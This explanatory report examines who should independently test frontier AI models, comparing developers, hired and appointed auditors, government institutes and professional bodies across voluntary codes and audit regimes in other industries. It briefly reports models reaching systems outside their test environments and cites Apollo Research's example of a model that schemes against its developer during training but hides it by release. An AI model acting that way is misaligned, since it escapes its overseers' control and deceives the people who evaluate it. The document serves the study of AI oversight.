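# Who should independently test advanced AI systems: the developer, private auditors, governments or professional bodies

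## What external testing covers and what an evaluator needs

External testing is the examination of an advanced AI model, or of the company that built it, by people who do not work for that company. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few companies build (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known). Developers, the companies that train these models and decide when to release them, already test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a developer that finds a problem may have to delay a product, and outsiders mostly cannot check what it reports. Voluntary codes therefore ask for testing by outsiders, but they do not settle who those outsiders should be.

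The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation running it. It defines verification as confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technology and claims by someone qualified, who then gives an assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Under these definitions, testing a model on 500 chemistry questions is an evaluation, checking that the developer published the true score is verification, and an auditor might well do both. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more loosely, to include exploratory evaluations and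 continuous monitoring. An evaluator is anyone who does any of this work, whether a firm, a charity or a ministry.

### The model, the developer's security and its governance

Stein and colleagues sort the things an evaluator can examine into the model, the developer's security and the developer's governance.

Evaluators can test the model itself in several ways. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that are fairly cheap to run and largely automatic. In adversarial tests, people who know a dangerous field try to get the model to do things it should not, such as produce instructions for a cyberattack. Studies of effects on people are slower, because the evaluator has to watch what users manage to do with the model's help.

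A security evaluator checks whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could get at the developer's software and data, which means examining locks and guards as well as networks. A governance evaluator relies mostly on documents and interviews to find out who is responsible for which risk, at what point the company would hold a model back, and what it plans to do if something goes badly wrong.

A test of the model covers only part of the risk. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation from one component. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request in testing, a thief who copies its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can train the refusals away. A developer can also do harm by using a model internally without ever releasing it, and a test tied to release would miss this.

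### Designing the test, collecting the evidence, judging it

Stein and colleagues divide any such test into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence and writing the report. Even a simple benchmark needs someone with subject knowledge to write or choose the questions, engineers to run the model on them, and someone to decide whether the score is alarming.

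Different bodies can take different steps. Suppose the worry is that a model could help a novice make progress towards a biological weapon. Benchmarks no longer rule this out. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result does not show whether a model can help a beginner with laboratory work, which a research group called Active Site tried to find out in the summer of 2025.

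Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the core sequence, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or more than doubled success. These results apply to the models of mid-2025, not those of late 2026.

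The trial is useful here because many parties had a role in it. Active Site ran it, and one of the senior authors also worked at METR. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups. Two couriers carried the samples so that the staff who scored them did not know which participants had used AI. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design, and it authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provided part of the funding and had a seat on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the Forum on aspects of the design but gave it no authority over them.

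SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, Homeland Security News Wire reports. Neither had to run the laboratory to find this. Incorrect advice, as well as clumsiness at the bench, had held the novices back, so a model that gave better advice might help them more.

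An evaluator can also borrow the design of its tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of novices working on screen, drew on eight named test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam.

In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should both generate facts and analyse them, since the skills seem so different. He classes the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as generating facts, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report as analysing evidence. Whether or not the two jobs should be separated, the distinction helps in judging claims that a test was independent. If the developer chose the questions, or decided alone what counts as a worrying score, having an outsider run the test adds little independence.

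### Compliance and adequacy

By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will keep the most serious risks of its models to an acceptable level. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an outsider can evaluate a developer's framework. In a compliance audit, the evaluator checks whether the developer does what the framework says or what a law requires. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework would be good enough even if the developer followed it fully. They prefer the word "review" for checks against a company's own rules and keep "audit" for legal duties and more formal work, but in both cases the evaluator is checking compliance.

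Suppose a developer's framework commits it to run the novice trial before each major release, and to hold the release if the AI group does more than twice as well. Whether it ran the trial and held the release when required are compliance questions, which company records would largely answer. But nobody can settle from those records whether "twice as well" is the right threshold, or whether a trial with novices is enough when the greater danger might be a model that helps a team of trained experts.

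A developer can pass a compliance audit by promising little. Brundage and colleagues point out that verification is worth almost nothing when a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, and they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. But those standards are thin. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a US civil-society group, notes little agreement on which risks are key or how they might arise. Liability is another obstacle. In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report, one commenter held that if auditors can be sued for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. That favors compliance checks, which can often take this form, because an auditor can rarely give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer's safety measures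 are adequate.

### Independence, competence, capacity and access

Stein and colleagues list four things an evaluator needs. Independence is freedom from ties that would give the evaluator a reason to please the developer, such as being on its payroll, needing it for the next contract, or needing its permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues add freedom from political influence, which matters when governments do the testing. Competence is skill and experience in the kind of test at hand. Capacity, which Stein and colleagues call "resources", is staff, money and computing power, and the ability to move them quickly. Access is how much of the evidence the evaluator can see.

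For the model itself, access comes in three depths, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the internals, for example the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words.
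- With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the model's full internal workings and can also train it further, to find out what it is capable of when pushed.

Researchers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access in different places. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Brundage and colleagues classify seeing that reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues allow it under black-box access, along with using versions of the model that do not refuse requests. Readers who see "black-box access" in a test report should therefore check what access the evaluator had.

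Charnock and colleagues also count information (such as the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results) and time as part of access. Apollo Research (a private evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A law could change the terms of access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, commented in April on a draft EU rule that could give the European Commission access to a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and whatever the developer's own employees can reach.

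An evaluator that gains more of one of the four often loses some of another.

An evaluator with no legal right of access sees only what the developer allows, so it is hard for it to have both access and independence. A reader of Shlegeris's post compared this to having a sibling who tells you everything until the day you report them to your parents, and cited Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about fraud at Enron because it could not afford to lose the client. Shlegeris agreed that the tension is concerning, but said that his own organisation, Redwood, mostly avoids it because it does not depend much on official relationships with developers. That solution is available only to evaluators that can do their work without privileged access.

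Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who has seen a model's internals can leak them or have them stolen by a hacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to break into data held by the bank Capital One. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer that limits access is worried about security or just wants to avoid scrutiny.

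Testing capacity is scarce, and developers have a lot of it. The UK government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity effort with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's remit is still vague and it may never test those two companies, but if it does, it will be testing companies that support its work.

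Time is a tighter limit than money. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which METR describes as comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. But it took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Developers typically leave days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick benchmarks, which evaluators can still run on every model. METR says this works only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

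Evaluators need both competence and independence, which are hard to combine because much of the knowledge of how frontier models behave is held by people who work for the developers or did until recently. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction. Such rules make evaluators more credible but shrink an already small pool of people who could do the job.

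### The candidates

The developer can evaluate its own model. Its testing teams know the model best, and it can add an internal audit function. The 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes this function as a source of assurance that reports directly to the board.

Hired evaluators are outside firms or non-profits that the developer chooses and pays. Homewood and colleagues list types of organisation a developer could use, including the big accounting firms, law firms and specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research, though these may not all charge a fee. Some outside work is meant to help the developer rather than check its work. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one use of outside assessors, in which they provide expertise or extra staff during busy periods.

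Appointed evaluators may be the very same firms, but someone other than the developer, such as a public authority, picks them.

Government bodies test models with their own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that both found problems that developers then fixed. Nine countries and the European Union work together on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

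Stein and colleagues drew on the auditing literature for a rough picture of how these four compare.

| Evaluator | Independence | Capacity | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Serves private interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Internal |
| Hired evaluator | Has reason to be lenient, to be chosen again | Flexible supply of firms | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
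| Appointed evaluator | Has reason to do good work, to be chosen again | Slowed by tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Government body | Under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Clearances and legal mandates |

These are ideal types. Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors do have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

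The table omits professional bodies because they do not test systems. They qualify individual practitioners, set a code of conduct and can discipline members who break it, as they do for doctors and accountants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which studied whether AI assurance should become a similar profession, found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. A member of such a body could work for a developer, a private auditor or a government.

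## What the voluntary codes ask for and what they leave open

Since 2023 governments have written outside testing into several voluntary codes. Most let the developer choose who does the testing. They are also vague about who pays the evaluator, what access it gets, what gets published and what happens after a bad result.

### The Hiroshima sentence

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under its first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including through "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" such as red-teaming (adversarial testing). They should test in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release, for risks ranging from chemical weapons to models that copy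 themselves.

The code's sentence on testing, though, applies the word "independent" to the measures and mentions no independent body. The code doesn't specify who picks the evaluator or who pays. The closest it comes to a rule on access is a request that developers keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable to support testing, which helps an outsider only if the developer hands over the records. Under the code, developers should write and publish a report on each significant new release, with details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming, but evaluators get no right to publish their own. After a bad result, the developer should apply "appropriate" mitigation and decides what is appropriate.

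At least four very different arrangements would satisfy the Hiroshima sentence:

- A developer hires the consultancy that helped design its safeguards, gives it black-box access for a week and keeps the findings private.
- A developer opens its model to a public contest, where volunteers win prizes for making it misbehave.
- A developer lends an unreleased model, with its refusals removed, to a government institute, whose staff report to the company and to ministers but not to the public.
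- A public authority picks an audit firm and pays it out of a levy on developers. The firm inspects the model's internals and publishes what it finds, and the developer delays release until it has fixed the problems.

The consultancy has the weakest claim to be independent, but the Hiroshima code has no definition that would exclude it. If all four developers announced that they had followed the code, a reader could not tell what each had done.

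### Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024

The White House had already obtained a similar promise from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording. For major public releases, companies would develop a detailed red-teaming regime that included "drawing on independent domain experts". This describes the outsiders, but as individuals who contribute knowledge. A chemist who spent two days helping the company's own team would seem to count, even if the company designed the test and interpreted the results.

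The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company could release a model slightly behind the leader without testing it and still comply. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Companies were to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, as far as they could do so responsibly. The White House set no consequence for a bad result and, as Wang and colleagues point out, created no way to monitor whether companies kept the commitments.

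Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which might come from independent third parties, the company's home government, or other bodies which that government considers suitable. Each company is free to choose any, all or none of these evaluators. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and safety frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders take part.

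The Seoul commitments are stronger on what follows a bad test result. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. However, each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from its government and others as it sees fit, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one.

### The accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of those companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers. Companies put controls on their models, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator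 also checks them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

The outside assessor's job is to check whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment of whether the controls are adequate, because the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could perhaps do the work without ever prompting the model.

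The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, though the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, observes that the signatories did not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One of them might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

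The accord is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Leaders of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, came to the meeting but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

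On 3 December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some dates. Each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). "Hire" means that the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's task may also have changed, since monitoring the safety of a model sounds broader than checking whether controls work, though this could just be loose drafting.

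Companies must hire the auditor by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place for their controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against for up to a month. The board committees also aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board could easily hold its first review without an auditor's report.

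The same government had already shown that a voluntary scheme can specify who does the testing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the final order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the public did not know its terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported a few days later that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, and that companies invited to a briefing that day had yet to see the details.

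### The European code

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta, which later signed the White House accord, declined to sign the European code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

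That chapter covers outside testing in far more detail than the other texts. It applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. Signatories must test such a model themselves and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test it. To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience of evaluating models, and information security good enough for the access it will get. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees.

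In return, the developer must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the questions and prepare its next model for them. After release, the developer must give a number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

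A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The second is when the developer searched early enough for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

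The developer must then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must attach any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why it chose them, or justify using none. This is the biggest practical difference from the Hiroshima code, because an official can review the explanation and ask for a better one.

The developer still appoints its own evaluator. The exemption for failed searches also gives developers a reason to offer poor terms, since evaluators are then less likely to accept. The requirement to search early reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

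| Text | Who tests | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Developer reports evaluations and red-teaming results | "Appropriate" mitigation |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Developer, drawing on independent experts | Not stated | Not stated | Developer reports its safety evaluations | Not stated |
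| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Third parties, governments or others, "as appropriate" | Not stated | Not stated | Developer explains the role of outsiders, if any | No deployment if risk stays above the developer's own thresholds |
| EU code, 2025 | Qualified independent evaluators, with exemptions | Developer appoints | "Adequate" access, information and time | Reports go to the AI Office | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
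| US executive order, June 2026 | Government | Government | Terms not public in early August | Terms not public in early August | Developer still decides on release |
| White House accord, 2026 | External auditor or evaluator | Developer hires | Not stated | Reports go to a board committee | Developer fixes the problem, overseen by its board |

### How developers filled the blank

The G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring the Hiroshima code. The result is a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. It includes a question on whether and how a developer uses independent outside expertise to assess risks. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including large American developers and Japanese electronics and telecoms groups. They answer in their own words, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The reports therefore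 show what each company chooses to describe, but they are less useful for comparing companies, because "external testing" could mean testing by a government institute in one report and a reward scheme for people who find bugs in another.

Wang and colleagues provide a better check on what companies did. They scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments by turning the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, which is respectable, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments themselves. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

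Eight of the sixteen companies got credit for external red-teaming. Three of them (Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI) got it only for joining the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. The flagship models that the study lists for Cohere and Stability AI came out in 2024, so the event cannot have tested them.

IBM had worked with an outside company to red-team its Granite models but got no credit, because it published no information on how the exercise was run. Apple used external participants and got no credit either. The researchers rewarded only structured, organised exercises that the company had described in public. But the commitment is so loosely worded that whoever scores it has to supply most of the standard, and a different rule, equally consistent with the wording, could have put IBM ahead of Cohere.

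Other indicators suggest that the testing may have been limited, or at least that companies reported little of it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Google described three types of external testing in its technical report on Gemini but did not report the results.

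A company that scored zero in this study may have done the work without publishing proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, since the companies had never promised to publish proof, apart from the commitment on public reporting. It is also unclear from the scores whether the commitments caused any company to test more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members may already have been doing more of this work before they made the commitments.

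Google faced a more public argument the following year. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled as experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Documents published over the next few weeks mentioned external testing but did not name the testers. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties checked its models. It told Time magazine that the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the Institute had received the model only after the March release.

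The parliamentarians had a point in saying that Google broke its word, because the Seoul signatories had agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, and members of the public could use this one from March. But the commitments have no deadline for publishing a report and no requirement to name testers, and they include outside evaluations in the assessment only "as appropriate". It is also unclear under them whether an experimental release counts as deployment. There would have been much less to argue about if Google had had to publish a list of its testers on the day of release, with the dates when each one got access. Instead, it took five months and a journalist's inquiry for the most important fact to emerge, which was that the government's testers got access after the public did.

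### Whether a code should name the evaluator

Some of this vagueness is defensible. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a code that named them would give them either a monopoly or more work than they could do. Testing methods also go out of date quickly. A code written in 2023 might well have relied on question-and-answer tests for biological risk, which METR found much less informative two years later.

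National systems also differ. The companies that signed at Seoul came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and not all of those countries had a government institute ready to test models. The Hiroshima code expressly allows jurisdictions to implement it in their own ways. Wang and colleagues criticise vague commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. Desai adds that smaller developers will stay out of the assurance process if it is too expensive.

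The shortage of evaluators is a good reason for a code not to name particular organisations, but it doesn't justify leaving out the conditions an evaluator must meet. A code can set those conditions and excuse developers who cannot find an evaluator that meets them, as the European code does.

The shortage of private assessors may even be an argument for naming the government as the tester. A proposed US framework assumes a supply of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on the framework, points out that somebody would have to build that supply from scratch. It adds that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. But the government has a capacity problem too. The same framework would require developers to undergo tests by the US Center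 for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but would let them go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff and good enough tools to finish on time.

The argument from changing methods applies to the content of the tests but not to most of the rules on independence. New benchmarks will not weaken the case for barring evaluators from assessing safeguards they helped to design, or for requiring that they be free to report bad news.

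National differences are the strongest reason for leaving the choice of testing body open. But even a code meant for many countries could require each developer to publish who tested the model, who chose and paid them, what access they had and for how long, and which risks they did not examine. A French company could comply by using a private firm, and a Korean company by using a public institute. Some details would have to stay confidential for security reasons, but seldom the evaluator's name or the test dates. Without this information, outsiders cannot compare the results, so letting companies try different approaches has little value.

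None of this proves that a more specific code produces better testing. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better, and the European rules are too recent to settle the question. The six signatories of the White House accord will provide some evidence soon. They have until 31 December to choose their auditors, and each must decide for itself what makes an auditor independent.

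## Deciding which tests need an independent evaluator

Government scientists with security clearances would be wasted on checking whether a developer published its safety report on time, while an accounting firm could do little to find out whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Two published schemes help match evaluators to tests. Stein and colleagues looked at how other industries run their audits and worked out when a public body should do the work itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out how much an evaluator must see, and for how long, before others should rely on its conclusions.

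### Who audits in nine other fields

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. The researchers mostly chose sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and in which companies file many patents, so that the cases would resemble AI.

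For each case, the study recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. It then scored each field from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using publicly available figures as stand-ins for things that are hard to measure. It scored advanced AI on the same factors, but often without settling on one score.

| Factor | Stand-in | Score for advanced AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
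| Harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register | Low or high, depending on how the industry develops |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant international standards, and the share still in draft | High, possibly medium |
| Cost of verifying claims | How invasive the test procedure is | Medium, possibly high |
| Sensitivity of the information | Official secrecy requirements | Low, possibly high |
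| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, which rises as fewer firms hold more of the market | High, possibly medium |
| Rarity of the skills | Typical salary | High, possibly medium |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | Medium |

Harm, uncertainty, verification cost and sensitivity together make up what the researchers call "criticality".

Public bodies take part in all three audit steps for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software and online platforms, which also have the highest average scores, in that order. Radio devices, company accounts and credit ratings score lowest. In those fields, the regulator mostly writes the rules and leaves private parties to collect and judge the evidence, partly because there are too many products, such as new radio devices, for any regulator to test them all itself.

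Advanced AI's average score ranged from 1.7, close to credit ratings (1.5), to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66), so the scores don't show where AI belongs. The case for treating it like aviation rests on a judgement that potentially catastrophic and poorly understood risks call for caution.

Some of the proxy measures are crude. The search for nuclear plant cybersecurity returned 43 million news results and the search for planes returned 11.8 million, which can hardly reflect public concern. Radio devices scored high on sensitivity and medical software scored low, the opposite of what one would expect from who audits them. The researchers concede that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary.

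They also concede a bigger limitation, that they describe who audits in other industries but do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works well when the evaluator's characteristics fit the task. Credit ratings cast some doubt on that assumption. With such low scores, private firms should handle ratings well, yet before the 2008 financial crisis private agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that regulators have usually done some of the auditing themselves where a failure could be very harmful and a company's claims are hard to check.

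### From the cases to a rule

A regulator using the method first assesses criticality. If the harm could be severe, the risk is uncertain, the claims are costly to check and the information is sensitive, the evaluator should be a public body or someone it appoints. Stein and colleagues accept an evaluator chosen by the developer only where the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure.

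The regulator then asks who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them efficiently. The answer depends heavily on the number of audits. A government can do much of the work itself when there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few major models a year, even if it is slower than a private firm, but it would need private help with hundreds of developers. Finally, the regulator chooses the type of evaluator, giving the most weight to independence for a critical test and more weight to speed and price for a routine one.

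For advanced AI, the researchers arrive at this division of labour:

| Part of the examination | Who should do it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box and white-box model tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security | Public bodies, with experts they appoint | Severe and uncertain risks, sensitive information, costly checks |
| Black-box model tests, such as benchmarks | Private evaluators under public oversight | Less sensitive information; competition may improve the methods |
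| Security | Private auditors under public oversight, except where a leak of the information could harm the public | Mature practice in other industries |
| Governance | Private auditors under public oversight | Mature practice in other industries |

Public oversight here means accrediting private auditors, setting quality standards and penalising auditors who fall short of them. For the critical tests, the researchers suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The team would need a rule that stops the developer's staff from helping to decide the verdict, because otherwise there is little point in using a public body.

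This division need not be permanent. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more of the work. Aviation regulators also delegate some certification to manufacturers' own staff. If AI follows the same path, governments should do a lot of testing early on, while methods are immature, and less later. A government that waits for a private market to mature before it starts testing will find it harder to judge how good the private auditors are.

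Technology could also change which tests need to stay in public hands. Sensitive information is one reason to keep a test there, and in August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tried a way to protect some of it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment, where Google could not read the test questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam paper.

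A private evaluator might one day run confidential tests this way without a government's facilities. But the pilot used a model small enough to fit on one chip, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code. The grader also still sees the answers, which may be the dangerous part of a biological test.

In an essay that MINT Research summarises, Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators add most where the developer has little commercial reason to look for failures. Developers already look for failures that make their products worse, and their own engineers are best placed to find them. Apollo's example of where outsiders are needed is a model that schemes against its developer partway through training but no longer shows it by release. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it stands to gain from the argument. Still, the suggestion is a useful addition to the criticality factors, because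 a developer left to itself might do only one of two equally critical tests well.

### How many public staff this would take

If governments take on the critical tests, they need people to run them. To estimate how many, Stein and colleagues took existing US regulators, divided the number of audit staff at each by the revenue of the industry it oversees, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024.

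Aviation has about 1,800 audit staff, which scales to 600 to 900 for AI. Medical devices have 1,200, which scales to 100 to 200. For company accounts, credit ratings and radio devices, where private parties do most of the work, the scaled figure is fewer than 30. The researchers conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of audit staff if AI remains critical and a few firms still dominate it. Many would have to be specialists, since more than 70% of the relevant staff at the aviation and medical device regulators are technical.

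Nuclear cybersecurity gives the highest but least reliable figure, between 1,250 and 2,000. The researchers divided the number of staff by a rough guess at the size of the market. They list 36 staff and a market of about $0.36 billion, which gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 67 they used. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits, as they acknowledge, because a company's sales can triple without it releasing any more models.

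They also asked experts how many people each job would take for a single model. Eleven replied, from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. If AI proved highly critical, they expected the following within one to three years:

- Automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week.
- Collecting the documents on a developer's risk and quality management would take one to three people for up to eight weeks.
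- Cybersecurity tests would take two to five people for a month.
- Adversarial testing by specialists in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would take 10 to 100 people for a month.

The range for adversarial testing is too wide to plan a budget on, and the estimates date from early 2024. But comparing the estimates shows that the tests most in need of a public body also need the most people, so a government that takes on only the critical tests still takes on most of the labour.

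### How far to trust the result

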